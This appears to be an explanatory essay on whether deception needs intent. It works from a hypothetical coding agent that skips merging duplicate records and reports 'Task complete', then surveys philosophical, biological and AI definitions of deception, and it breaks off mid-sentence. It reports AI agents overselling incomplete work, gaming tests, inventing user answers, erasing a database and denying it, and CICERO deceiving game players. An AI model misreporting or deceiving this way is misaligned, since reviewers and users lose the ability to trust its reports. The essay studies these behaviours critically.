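# Deception Without Intent: Is Hiding a Problem Without Meaning To as Bad as Lying?

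## What does it mean to deceive without intending to?

Unintended deception occurs when someone or something regularly causes false beliefs without aiming to. Many philosophers would reject the phrase because they think a person can only deceive on purpose, while others accept it. The subject matters more now that AI systems write software, reports and research for people who check only a fraction of the work. Such a system can produce work that looks sound but contains a fault. It is often unclear whether the system intended this and how much its intent matters.

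A coding agent is a language model that can edit files and run commands on a computer without a person approving each step. Suppose a developer asks one to move a firm's customer records into a new database and merge duplicate accounts. The merging is the hard part, because the agent has to work out carefully whether two J. Smiths are the same person. The agent copies the records, converts the dates and rebuilds the search index, but skips the merging. It then submits a report headed "Task complete" that lists the steps it finished, each with a checkmark, and leaves out the merging. The reviewer, meaning the person or AI system that checks the work and decides whether to accept it, reads the list and concludes that nothing is missing. The duplicates are now a hidden problem, which is a fault in the work that the reviewer believes isn't there.

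Ryan Greenblatt describes something close to this in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an account of working with Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, two models from the AI company Anthropic. Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published paper and try some variations, and the model often skipped substantial parts without mentioning it. It tended to skip the tricky parts, where a gap would not be obvious at a glance. Its final messages contained long lists of what it had done, sometimes with checkmarks. Yet when Greenblatt asked whether it had completed the full instructions, it typically answered immediately that it had not.

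Greenblatt gives these models unusually hard tasks and leaves them running alone for long stretches, which probably makes the behaviour more common than it is for most users. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, an analysis of 8,600 real sessions, gives a better idea of the ordinary rate. It looked for "overselling", where an agent's messages would lead a reasonable user to think the work is more complete or better checked than the record supports, and found severe cases in 1.8% of the sessions from SWE-chat, a public dataset. The rate may be falling, since Anthropic reports that a later model, Mythos 5.1, is less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it has completed a task.

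### Four causes of the same report

The report on the customer records could have come about in at least four ways, and the reviewer would read identical words in each.

The agent may have planned to mislead. If so, it noticed that the merging had not been done, expected the reviewer to reject the work on finding out, and chose its words to hide the omission. Here, an agent intends to deceive when it aims to give the reviewer a false belief and writes the report to produce that belief.

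Whether the agent also lied depends on its exact words. The most widely accepted definition of lying, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), has four conditions: the speaker makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. "Task complete" meets all four if the agent planned the deception. Without those two words, the agent would still have deceived but not lied, because every remaining line is true. The encyclopedia gives the example of Mary, whose boyfriend asks if she has seen her ex, Valentino, this week. She answers that Valentino has been sick with mononucleosis for two weeks, which is true, but she had a date with him the night before. Philosophers call this a palter. People can also deceive by keeping quiet, which the standard definition doesn't count as lying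 unless the silence is an agreed signal. A lie that nobody believes is still a lie, but deception has to succeed, so an agent whose reviewer spots the missing step hasn't deceived anyone.

Alternatively, a trained habit may have produced the report. Suppose that reports with a confident heading and a column of checkmarks earned high marks during training. The agent now writes them at the end of any long job, much as people sign letters "yours sincerely" out of habit. It doesn't need to predict what the reviewer will believe. In the Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt leans towards this kind of explanation and suspects a jumble of learned drives that did well in training. Greenblatt has not seen Anthropic's models tell a direct and obviously intentional lie.

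Habit is hard to distinguish from planning, though. Fu's *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents* describes agents that reason in writing about which tests the evaluation will probably run, write a couple of easy ones, and declare the job done once those pass. Predicting the tests looks like planning, but it may also be a habit learned in training. Fu, who trains such agents, finds the failure "surprisingly hard to categorize".

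The agent may have made a mistake. Perhaps it saw "merge finished" in a log and thought this referred to the accounts, when it referred to two branches of the code. A false statement that the speaker believes is an honest error rather than a lie, but the reviewer still ends up with the false belief. Many philosophers use "mislead" for causing false beliefs with or without intention, and keep "deceive" for the intentional cases. Unintended deception also has to be regular, so a single misread log doesn't count. An agent that misreads logs mainly when the misreading makes its work look finished could count, even if it believes every report it writes.

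The remaining possibility is indifference, meaning that whether the task was complete had no effect on how the agent came to write "Task complete". The philosopher Harry Frankfurt calls this kind of speech bullshit. The University of Kent's *Learning from AI's Bullshit* explains that a liar has to care enough about the truth to steer someone away from it, while a bullshitter wants to seem competent and may not know what is true. Indifference can overlap with habit, since a habit may operate regardless of the facts. But a habit can also depend on the facts, for instance if it sets in only after the agent has skipped something.

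An example in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* shows how hard it can be to tell indifference from error. An agent was supposed to interview a user about design decisions and save the answers for other agents to follow. The question tool was broken and returned an empty reply to all sixteen questions. After each one, the agent's reasoning named a specific choice the user had supposedly made, and the agent then saved these choices as settled decisions. The user, who had never seen a question, asked where the answers came from. The scoring rules do not count this as a mistake, because a mistake requires something to misread, such as an exit code or a partial output, and an empty reply is no basis for sixteen specific answers. That seems right for scoring, but it classifies cases by the evidence the agent had. It leaves open what the agent believed, if it believed anything, since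 its reasoning stated the invented answers as fact.

### What training rewards and what the reviewer sees

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It predicts the next chunk from the text so far, adds it, and repeats (Lambert, 2026, *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*). The model learns to do this from examples, not from rules written by its developers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes the stages of this process. In pre-training, the model works through billions or trillions of examples. Whenever it makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts its "weights", which are the strengths of the connections between its internal units. After weeks or months, the model has learned a great deal about language and the world and can continue almost any text plausibly, but it is not yet a good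 assistant.

Post-training turns it into one. Developers give the model further examples of the kind of work they want, and they use reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. In mathematics or programming, an automatic check can often supply the reward. For much else, the reward comes from people, in a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Usually, people compare two answers and pick the better one, a second model learns to predict their picks, and the language model trains to score well with that second model. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the method uses recorded preferences as a proxy because nobody can write down precisely what people want from an answer.

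A rater's score is only a proxy for good work, and it can reward the wrong thing. Imagine that a rater sees two versions of the database report during training. One has its full column of checkmarks, and the other admits that the agent could not merge the duplicates. If the rater cannot see that the first agent also left the duplicates unmerged, its report looks like better work and gets the higher score. Training then makes reports of that kind more likely, even if nobody wants to fool a reviewer. An admission of failure can easily look unhelpful to a rater. Natalie Bidnick Andreas, of the University of Texas at Austin, explains in *Would AI Lie to You?*, published in Communications of the ACM, that when raters consistently mark a type of reply as unhelpful, the model learns to avoid replies like it.

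The reviewer of the finished agent is in much the same position as the rater. There is no written rule to look up, only a very large set of numbers. The agent leaves a record of the commands it ran, but that record can be enormous, and a reviewer who read all of it would save little time by using the agent. Many models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, which helps up to a point. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes Mythos 5's reasoning text as denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models, and notes that the model does not always put into words its awareness that someone is grading it. The shortcomings listed in the same document include a case in which Claude said it had tested work end to end when it had not.

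Having a second AI check the work doesn't reliably catch the problem. Greenblatt's Redwood Research essay reports write-ups that convinced AI reviewers of achievements that never happened, occasionally even when the reviewers were told to look for the exact type of cheating involved.

### Wrong and dangerous are different questions

The moral question about the customer records is whether unintended deception is as wrong as lying, which concerns blame and what the reviewer could fairly resent. The practical question is whether it is as dangerous, which depends on how much harm it causes and how hard it is to detect. The answers can differ. A husband who praises a dress he finds ugly has lied, but he does little harm. A stuck fuel gauge can leave a pilot over the sea with an empty tank, even though a gauge cannot wrong anyone.

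Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, similarly separates danger from blame. A system that can persuade voters to support an authoritarian, or its operators to connect it to other computers, is a danger "regardless of what's going on inside its head". Tarsney therefore wants protective standards based on a system's effects on people, while allowing that its mental states may bear on whether it deserves blame. Intent can also matter in practice, because a system that intends to deceive might mislead people in a wider range of circumstances than one that does not.

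The qualification matters for the database because the four causes may have different effects later. On the day the reviewer signs off, the damage is the same under all four, and customers with two accounts will get two bills. But if the reviewer starts checking for duplicates, an agent with a plan might hide the next gap somewhere else, whereas an agent that had misread a log would have no reason to. The cause also affects whom the reviewer can blame. A reviewer who learns of a plan has a grievance against the agent, if an agent can be the target of one, while one who learns of a bad habit may have a better case against the company that trained the agent.

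A common reply is that AI cannot lie, because lying means saying something untrue on purpose so that someone will believe it, and an AI system has no intentions. James Hendler, a computer scientist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, lays out this argument in the Communications of the ACM article and rightly presents it as more about the definition of lying than about the machines. The article opens with a coding agent from Replit that erased a live database and then denied it. Whether or not we call the denial a lie, it would have the same effect on someone who believed it and looked elsewhere for the cause.

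So the argument doesn't settle the practical question. It doesn't settle the moral one either, because anyone who asks whether unintended deception is as wrong as lying already accepts that it isn't lying. People often do wrong without lying, for instance through carelessness, and the argument doesn't show whether the skipped merge is one of those wrongs.

The premise that language models have no intentions is also open to dispute. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, take seriously the question of whether models have beliefs, desires and intentions, and approach it through the models' internal representations and dispositions to act. Even if models do have intentions, that would not show that this agent intended to cause this false belief, since people have intentions and still misread logs. Others accept the premise but still allow that models can deceive. The AI ethics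 researcher Thilo Hagendorff, in remarks in the Lifeboat Foundation's *How does ChatGPT think?* (2024), calls it nonsensical to say that a language model has intentions, but not to say that one can deceive. That position needs a definition of deception that does not mention intentions, and the usual ones refer only to observable behaviour. Thormann (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, objects that such definitions do not consistently distinguish deception from error.

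## Can there be deception with no intention behind it?

A definition of deception that leaves out intention needs another way to distinguish deception from error. Philosophers, mostly thinking about animals, have proposed using either the benefit to the deceiver or the function of the deceiver's behaviour, meaning the effect that explains why the behaviour exists. Under either criterion, an orchid can deceive a bee, but not every false statement is a deception. Function is the better criterion, but it depends on historical facts that are often hard to get.

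### The traditional definition and its repairs

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. This doesn't require a statement. For example, someone who packs a suitcase as if for a holiday, so that a watching thief will think the house is about to be empty, deceives the thief.

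Philosophers have proposed a series of changes to the traditional definition of deception. Suppose Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe, but he convinces Gertrude that it is, and the bridge turns out to be dangerous. Michael never believed that the bridge was unsafe, so under the traditional definition he did not deceive her. Under Thomas Carson's version he did, because it requires only that the deceiver intentionally causes a false belief and does not believe it to be true. By the same reasoning, the agent that skipped merging the customer records could have deceived the reviewer even if it had no view about whether the merging was done, as long as it aimed to make the reviewer think so.

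Another revision to the definition covers people who cause someone to keep a false belief they would otherwise have given up. The deceiver also has to work through evidence. Andrew deceives Ben if he writes a book that purports to prove that England has vampires and the book convinces Ben, but not if he makes Ben believe it by operating on his brain.

In 1977, Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan widened the definition much further. They included making someone lose a true belief or never gain it, as when a man hides part of the newspaper so that his wife won't read about an earthquake. They also included omissions, so an employee who knows that the company forced out its chief executive for mismanaging funds deceives a colleague by letting them believe a news story about ill health. Finally, they dropped the requirement of intention, so that a person deceives another by causing or allowing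 them to gain or keep a false belief, or to lose or go without a true one.

Critics reply that lacking a true belief is only ignorance. Someone who doesn't know the capital of Estonia hasn't made the same mistake as someone who thinks it is Riga. That seems right, but it doesn't rule out deception by omission, since silence can also leave people with false beliefs, as it did with the reviewer of the customer records.

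Dropping the requirement of intention causes more problems, as two of the encyclopedia's examples show. In the first, Steffi knows about a talk on Friday on the philosopher David Lewis and the Christians. She tells Paul there is a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", and he assumes she means C. S. Lewis. Her statement is true, and she gives him the false belief inadvertently. In the second, Steffi wrongly believes there is no philosophy talk on Friday and tells Paul so, and he believes her. This is an honest error, because she is passing on her own mistake.

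Chisholm and Feehan, Demos, Fuller, Adler and Gert hold that people can deceive inadvertently or by mistake. Linsky, van Horne, Barnes, Carson, Saul and Faulkner hold that deception has to be intentional. On their view, Steffi did not deceive Paul in either case, though Carson would say that she misled him.

The second camp has the stronger argument about Steffi. If she deceived Paul both times, then a forecaster who gets the weather wrong has deceived everyone who believed the forecast, and "deceive" means little more than "cause an error". But something other than intention might still separate deception from error.

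### Deceivers without minds

Some orchids look like female bees, and male bees spread the flowers' pollen by trying to mate with them. *Deception as Mimicry* (Artiga and Paternotte, 2023) uses this example to show that a deceiver need not send signals. In the most famous case, female *Photuris* fireflies imitate the mating flash of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that come to it.

An orchid has no intentions, and a firefly presumably has none about what other fireflies believe. Yet some orchids evolved to look like bees, so it is no accident when a bee mistakes one for another bee.

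In 2010, the philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed a definition of deception that doesn't require intention. Fallis and Lewis quote and criticise it in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*. A signal carries misinformation, on this definition, if it lowers the probability of the true state of the world or raises the probability of a false one. Such a signal is deceptive if senders use it systematically and it benefits the sender at the receiver's expense. Skyrms measures benefit and expense by comparing how each side does with how it would have done if the receiver had known the truth.

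The probabilities here describe how likely each state is, given that the signal has arrived, so the receiver doesn't need to think about odds. Benefit to the sender replaces intention. If misleading others helps a firefly survive and breed, evolution will tend to preserve the trick, so its victims' errors are not a coincidence.

### A signalling game with fireflies

The essay *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* turns the firefly story into a small game. A male firefly approaches a new patch of forest. The patch holds a mate with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6, and nothing with probability 1/2.

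Suppose the male gains 6 points if he finds a mate, loses 9 if he meets the predator, and loses 2 if the flight is wasted. Staying away is worth 0. Without any signal, flying in is worth (1/3 × 6) − (1/6 × 9) − (1/2 × 2) = −0.5 on average, so he stays away.

At first, only mates flash, so males evolve to fly towards flashes. Then a mutant predator starts to copy the flash. A male that sees the copy responds as if a mate were certain. The probability he assigns to a predator falls from 17% to zero just when one is waiting for him.

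Over many generations, more predators flash and the males adjust. Suppose every predator eventually flashes. Mates are twice as common as predators, so a flash now comes from a mate with probability 2/3 and from a predator with probability 1/3. Flying in is worth (2/3 × 6) − (1/3 × 9) = +1 on average, so the male still goes, even though he dies one time in three.

| What the male has to go on | Mate | Predator | Nothing |
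|---|---|---|---|
| No flash yet | 33% | 17% | 50% |
| A flash, when the mimic is new | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| A flash, after half of predators have become mimics and males have adjusted | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| A flash, after all predators have become mimics and males have adjusted | 67% | 33% | 0% |

Under Skyrms's definition, the predator's flash is deceptive even in the last row. The flash raises the probability of a mate from 33% to 67%, although no mate is there. If the male had known the truth, the predator would have missed its meal and the male would have kept 9 points.

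A real mate's flash also makes something false more probable, because it raises the probability of a predator from 17% to 33%. But the male does no worse than if he knew the truth, so the flash isn't deceptive. Without the conditions about who benefits and who is harmed, honest fireflies would count as deceivers too.

### Does the flash still mislead once males expect it?

Fallis and Lewis agree with Skyrms that a deceptive signal is a misleading one that benefits its sender, but they object to his test for what is misleading. Suppose a street performer hides a ball under one of three cups, and you turn over the third and find nothing. The probability that the ball is under each of the other two cups rises from 1/3 to 1/2. One of those cups is empty, so the probability of something false has gone up. By Skyrms's test, finding the third cup empty has misinformed you, even though you are plainly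 closer to finding the ball.

Fallis and Lewis propose instead that a signal misleads only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall. The new mimic's flash does that. But once all predators flash and the males have adjusted, a predator's flash correctly rules out "nothing" and doubles the probability of the predator that is really there. Fallis and Lewis accept the awkward result that this flash is sneaky but no longer deceptive.

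In *Altruistic Deception*, Birch (2019) objects that biologists treat this sort of mimicry as a core example of deception, so a definition for use in biology shouldn't exclude it. Birch also points out that different ways of measuring accuracy can give conflicting results.

In the third row of the table, half of predators flash, and a flash raises the probability of a predator from 17% to 20%. The logarithmic rule depends only on the probability given to the truth, so by that rule a predator's flash makes the male slightly more accurate. The Brier rule adds up the squared errors for all the possibilities, and by that rule his error grows from 1.06 to 1.28, because he has become so confident that he'll find a mate. The flash is therefore informative by the logarithmic rule and misleading by the Brier rule, and a biologist watching the fireflies would have no obvious way to choose between them.

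A reader's comment on *Maybe Lying Can’t Exist?!* gives a human version of the problem. Someone is looking for an object that is equally likely to be north, south, east or west. Everyone knows that two thirds of witnesses want to help and give the true direction, while one third want to hinder and give the opposite one. The object is in the north, and a hostile witness says "south". The seeker's probability for north rises from 1/4 to 1/3, but the probability for south rises from 1/4 to 2/3, so the seeker walks south. The witness has obviously deceived the seeker, even though the seeker now considers the truth more likely than before.

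The essay favours an explanation from Skyrms and Jeffrey Barrett, who take a signal's meaning from the part of the game in which sender and receiver want the same thing. Mates and males both gain from finding each other, so the flash means "mate", and a predator that uses it sends something false no matter how many males have learned to expect it. This explanation identifies what is wrong with the predator's flash, which works only because honest flashes exist, since males would soon stop coming if mates stopped flashing.

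Birch reaches a similar result without assigning meanings to signals. In a deceptive case, the receiver responds to the signal because that response benefits it in some other situation, which the signal makes more likely. The sender's strategy has also survived partly because receivers respond this way. Male fireflies approach flashes because mates flash, and predators exploit this. But an animal with only one alarm call for two kinds of predator deceives nobody, because running away is useful in both situations.

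### From benefit to function

Fallis and Lewis's second objection concerns the sender's benefit. In one of their games, a misleading signal earns the sender 4 points when it would earn nothing if the receiver knew the truth, so the sender benefits by Skyrms's measure. But a signal that reveals nothing would earn the sender 12. Natural selection would therefore make the misleading signal rarer over time, and when it does occur, it may be a fluke. The benefit has to explain why the sender keeps misleading the receiver, and doing better than under full disclosure doesn't show that it does.

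Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, drop the requirement of a benefit. On their account, something is deceptive if its function is to cause misinformation and it succeeds. They take a thing's function to be the effect that explains why it exists. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, so pumping is the function.

This separates deception from error without mentioning intentions. If a capuchin monkey wrongly thinks it has seen a predator and gives the alarm, the rest of the group forms a false belief. But capuchins have alarm calls because the calls have been right often enough, so their function isn't to misinform, and the monkey has made an honest error. The stick insect's shape exists because birds mistook its ancestors for twigs, so its function is to mislead. This also covers intended deception, because a person's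 intention can give an act its function. When Bill Clinton denied having had sexual relations with "that woman", the function of his words came from what he meant them to do.

The account also allows for deception that helps its victim. Artiga and Paternotte could only imagine such cases among animals, but Birch found a plausible real one. Adult pied babblers, birds of southern Africa, make a purring call when they bring food, and the young learn to come to it. After an alarm, adults make the same call without food, which draws the young away from the predator. This resembles a white lie, but Skyrms would not count it as deception because he requires harm to the receiver.

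Functions depend on the past. The first mutant predator to copy the fireflies' flash did so by chance, and no predator had yet survived by fooling a male in this way, so the flash didn't yet have the function of misleading. Artiga and Paternotte say that a similar case, in which a sudden mutation makes part of a population misuse a signal, is more like a collective error. The flash becomes deceptive later, once its success has helped it to spread. Fallis and Lewis conclude nearly the reverse, that the flash misleads males at the start and stops misleading them once they have adjusted.

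On the functional account, the first mimic fooled its victim completely but only by accident, because it was a single chance success. Mimicry becomes deceptive once it persists partly because it fools victims. The same test could apply to a habit that an animal, a person or a machine has learned. The agent's column of checkmarks would be deceptive in this sense only if training had preserved it partly because it gave raters a false impression.

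The weakest part of the 2017 account is that it doesn't define "misinformation". Birch notes that if the word has Skyrms's meaning, the single alarm call for two kinds of predator counts as deceptive after all, because it always raises the probability of the predator that isn't there.

In 2023, Artiga and Paternotte argued that deception requires the receiver to end up with a false representation of the world. Monarch and viceroy butterflies look alike and both taste bad. A bird that can't tell which one it is looking at is missing a fact but hasn't got anything wrong, so neither butterfly deceives it. A bird that mistakes a stick insect for a twig does meet this requirement. Artiga and Paternotte also gave up their earlier suggestion that keeping someone from learning a fact might be enough for deception.

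This answer requires knowing what the receiver represents, which is difficult with birds and harder still with bacteria. Birch's definition avoids the difficulty and is probably the better tool for a field biologist. The difficulty is small with human victims, because people can say what they believed.

### Misleading signals in a fair arrangement

Martínez raises a different problem, using a game that Skyrms had offered as an example of deception. Fallis and Lewis supply a story for it. A female animal is equally likely to be land-dwelling, amphibious or aquatic, and only she knows which. She sends a signal, and the male then chooses where they will mate. In each cell below, the first number is her payoff and the second is his.

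| Female's type | Dry land | Water | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land-dwelling | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| Amphibious | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| Aquatic | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

Females do best if the land-dwelling and amphibious ones send the same signal, because the male then plays it safe and chooses the beach. Females then average 10 points and males 8.67. Males do best if they can always choose the place that suits them, which gives them 10 points and females 4.67.

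Martínez, in *Deception as Cooperation*, considers a compromise halfway between the two, with payoffs of 7.33 for females and 9.33 for males. One way to achieve it is for land-dwelling females to send a "beach" signal 70% of the time and amphibious females 30% of the time. When an amphibious female sends it, the male's probability that she is amphibious drops from 33% to 30%, while his probability that she lives on land rises from 33% to 70%. The signal is misleading on Skyrms's test and on Fallis and Lewis's. She also gains from it, getting 10 points instead of the 2 she would have got from the truth. So the signal counts as deceptive, even though a neutral referee might have designed the arrangement to be fair to both sides.

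Martínez accepts the word "deception" but objects to the talk of manipulation that tends to come with it. A signal is one part of a system of communication, and whether anyone is being exploited depends on that system. This is a fair warning against reading hostility into a definition based only on probabilities and payoffs.

However, the case is a weaker counterexample to the functional view than it looks. The female benefits because the male can't tell whether she is amphibious or lives on land. She doesn't need him to lean towards the wrong answer. If the signal left him at 50–50, he would still choose the beach, where he is sure of 8 points, over an even chance of 10 or nothing. His false lean therefore adds nothing to her benefit and can't explain why she sends the signal. On the 2023 account, she would be hiding the truth rather than deceiving him. Fallis and Lewis's first example of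 clear deception uses the same payoffs, so it is open to the same doubt.

The compromise is also unstable. Martínez shows that none of the fair arrangements is an equilibrium, so at least one side could always do better by changing its behaviour. Animals following their own interests wouldn't keep to such an arrangement, but people might if they had promised to or if someone else had set the rules.

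### Fooling other people and oneself

People, unlike orchids and fireflies, have intentions, but *A Functional Analysis of Self-Deception* (Krstić, 2025) argues that human deception need not be deliberate. On this view, a person's behaviour is deceptive if and only if its function is to mislead, whether or not the person intends that.

A waiter may find that he earns more on evenings when he greets strangers like old friends. The diners tip well because they wrongly think he has taken a liking to them. He has never wondered why the greeting works, but he keeps doing it because it does. He is much like the firefly, which gets its meal without knowing what its flash means to the male. The waiter is after tips, but he gets them because of the diners' false belief, so that belief explains why the greeting has become his habit. The belief is therefore no accident, even though he never set out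 to cause it.

Krstić is mainly interested in people who deceive themselves. Suppose a friend keeps boasting that he is good at his job, though you have often seen him fail at it. If deceiving always takes an intention, he must have set out to make himself believe something he already thought was false. He would have to believe both that he is bad at the job and that he is good at it. He would also have to hide the plan from himself while carrying it out, since a trick rarely works on someone who knows about it. Some philosophers respond by dividing the mind into parts that deceive each other. Krstić replies that one part of the friend would then have deceived another, so the friend wouldn't have deceived himself.

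Alfred Mele avoids these paradoxes by arguing that people can deceive themselves without intending to. In his example, Sid loves his classmate Roz, who refuses to go out with him and reminds him that she has a boyfriend. Because Sid wants her to love him, he decides that she is playing hard to get and takes each refusal as evidence of her love. His wish distorts how he reads the evidence, though he never plans to fool himself.

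Krstić objects that this makes Sid's false belief a mistake, and that mistakes aren't deception. He borrows the philosopher J. L. Austin's distinction between mistakes and accidents. If you shoot your neighbour's donkey because you think it is yours, you have made a mistake. If you aim at your own donkey but it moves as you fire and you hit your neighbour's, that is an accident. Sid resembles the first shooter because he interprets Roz's behaviour, as he means to, but gets it wrong.

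On the functional view, people deceive themselves when their own behaviour misleads them and has the function of misleading. Because the behaviour serves to produce false beliefs, the resulting belief is not a mistake or an accident. People don't need to know that their behaviour has this function, so the paradoxes of self-deception never arise.

The same idea applies to hidden motives. A smoker who is afraid of quitting may not notice the fear, and may conclude that she smokes because she enjoys it. One theory treats this as self-deception simply because she drew a faulty conclusion about her motives. For Krstić that isn't enough, because the smoker's explanation would also have to persist because it misleads her, perhaps by sparing her from facing the fear. If she then tells her doctor that she smokes for pleasure, she is sincere, but the doctor ends up with the same false belief.

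Krstić's case against Mele rests on the premise that a mere mistake is never deception. He calls this one of our most fundamental intuitions, but Mele doesn't share it, and neither did Chisholm and Feehan. The premise is still reasonable, for the same reason it was reasonable to say that Steffi didn't deceive Paul. It is harder to show that a particular piece of behaviour has the function of misleading. Biologists can compare related species of firefly and observe what the flash attracts. For Sid, someone would have to show that he keeps misreading Roz because the false belief benefits him, such as by putting off a disappointment. He may just be bad at reading refusals when he is hopeful. He would behave the same way in either case, and he can't tell which explanation is true.

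## How has deception been defined for AI systems?

Some definitions of AI deception depend only on how a system's outputs affect people's beliefs, while others require the system to have something like an intention. Definitions in between depend on whether the false belief benefited the system. A planned lie can count as deception under all of them. They differ on whether to count sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear instead of what is accurate) and the report on the customer records, if the agent wrote it out of habit.

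Much of the disagreement arises because the definitions serve different purposes. A regulator needs a standard that outsiders can check, whereas someone looking for a plan inside a model needs to know what would count as a plan. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) reports that 39% of 18 papers on deceptive algorithms in games offered no formal definition of deception.

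### What the output does to people's beliefs

In *AI Deception* (2023), Park, Goldstein and colleagues define deception as systematically producing false beliefs "in the pursuit of some outcome other than the truth". They wanted to survey the risks without first settling whether AI systems have beliefs or goals, so they looked for patterns of behaviour that people would call deceptive in a human.

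One of Park and colleagues' examples is CICERO, which Meta built to play Diplomacy, a board game about making and breaking alliances. Playing as France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised England protection if anyone invaded there, and told Germany that they were ready to attack. England's false belief helped CICERO win, whether or not CICERO had any beliefs of its own. Park and colleagues think that even people who see a language model as merely playing roles should accept this, because a model can adopt a deceptive role.

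The word "systematically" is meant to exclude falsehoods that a system produces by accident. But the definition is still broad, because the "outcome other than the truth" can be pleasing users or imitating human text. A chatbot counts as deceptive if it imitates the many people who write that cracking your knuckles may give you arthritis. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) accepts the definition for classifying risks but finds it too coarse for explaining why a model produced a particular output. The model might have repeated a myth because it was common in its training text, or chosen a falsehood because of what it would lead someone to believe.

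Tarsney's definition also leaves out the system's outcome. On this definition, a statement is deceptive about a question if it tends to push the listener's beliefs away from those the listener would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, that is, after seeing all the available relevant information and having enough time to think it over.

The conditions are only semi-ideal because the listener doesn't have to reason well or draw the right conclusions. This means that researchers can put people in roughly that position and ask what they think, and that the listener's own judgement sets the standard. If the standard were whatever the evidence best supports, a chatbot could hide a vaccine's side effects from someone likely to overreact to them without being deceptive. Tarsney doesn't want AI systems to be paternalistic in this way.

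Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 60% chance that a used car is reliable, and would say 70% after reading everything about it. A sales chatbot that raises the buyer's estimate to 95% has deceived them, even though it moved them in the right direction, because their estimate is now further from 70% than when they started.

The chatbot could do this without saying anything false. Tarsney gives the example of a politician who says that "some people may have to pay higher taxes" under a plan that will raise everyone's. For the same reason, the report on the customer records could be deceptive even without the words "Task complete".

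However, Tarsney counts information as available only if it is available to humanity as a whole, for instance on the public internet. The agent's logs and the firm's records are private, so a reviewer under semi-ideal conditions might know no more about the merging than before. To cover coding agents, the definition would also have to count information that the reviewer could look up.

### Why hold AI to a stricter standard than people?

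A lot of ordinary human behaviour would be deceptive under Tarsney's definition. Lawyers tell juries they are confident of a client's innocence when they aren't. A carmaker may advertise a safety award and not mention that a competitor won one from a more credible organisation. We mostly put up with this because it is hard to police and the harm is manageable, since people expect it and know how to allow for it, and nobody is so much cleverer than everyone else that they can do unlimited damage with carefully chosen truths.

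Tarsney argues that AI weakens these protections. One system can write a different message for each of millions of people, or imitate a crowd on social media. Future systems may be far more persuasive than any human without violating ordinary standards of honesty. Rival persuaders might not cancel each other out, since one political party could gain an advantage by getting a new model a few months before the other does. People may come to trust AI systems too much to question them. Tarsney, for example, relies so heavily on navigation apps that an app could easily choose a route past particular billboards or restaurants.

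The point about trust also applies to coding agents, because a reviewer who uses one to save time has to accept much of its work without checking it. People don't usually discount a list of completed tasks the way they discount a salesman's enthusiasm.

A strict standard is hard to apply, though. To test a model directly, evaluators would have to compare what people believe before reading its output, what they believe afterwards, and what they would conclude if they had the evidence and time to think. They would need to repeat this for many people and many questions. Tarsney estimates that testing even one model would take thousands of hours of human work.

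In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) propose a standard that is easier to check. They want AI systems to avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when an AI system should have been able to tell. An assessor would consider what information the system had and what AI could do at the time, but not why the system made the statement. The acceptable level of doubt would depend on the context. A statement that is probably true could still fail if the system expressed far more confidence than was justified.

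Evans and colleagues considered requiring honesty instead, so that a system could only say what it believes. They found two main problems. It may be impossible to tell what a system believes, especially if its developer has made it hard to interpret. And if training rewards a system both for making a false statement and for believing what it says, the system may come to believe the falsehood. It would then pass an honesty test while misleading people. They call this "strategic delusion".

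"Task complete" is a negligent falsehood if the agent's own record shows that it never merged the accounts. Without those two words, every line of the report would be true, so the report would meet the standard. To deal with misleading truths, Evans and colleagues suggest asking follow-up questions, such as whether an impartial auditor would find the last statement misleading. This could well have worked here, since the models in Greenblatt's essay usually admitted skipping work as soon as he asked. Tarsney replies that people reading an advertisement or a political message often can't ask questions, and that those who can may not think of the right one.

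### What the system gains

Evans and colleagues also define an AI lie as a false statement that some process has strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no pressure to make it true. They explain this by asking what the system would have said if the facts, or its information about them, had been different. If its statements closely follow its interests but hardly depend on the facts, its falsehoods are lies. Unlike the usual definition of a human lie, this one requires no view about what the system believes.

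Dung (2025), in *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models*, also considers what the system gains, but aims to identify which systems can deceive. A system can deceive if it can cause false beliefs, or stop people from acquiring true ones, and does so because those false beliefs are "conducive to the entity's goals". Dung uses "goals" in a broad sense. A system has a goal if saying so helps to explain or predict its behaviour, just as it helps to say that a chess program wants to protect its king.

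This is only a minimum, and Dung then compares the systems that meet it along five dimensions: skillfulness, learning, deceptive inclination, explicitness and situational awareness. Skillfulness is how likely a system is to succeed in deceiving, and explicitness is whether it has explicit internal representations. A chatbot that flatters everyone in the same way and one that works out what each user wants to hear might both be capable of deception, but the second would probably score higher on skillfulness and explicitness.

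A more formal definition comes from Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, a survey with the same main title as the one by Park and colleagues. It draws on the study of animal signals, like the work on fireflies. A signaller sends a signal, and the receiver forms a belief and acts on it. The signal is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

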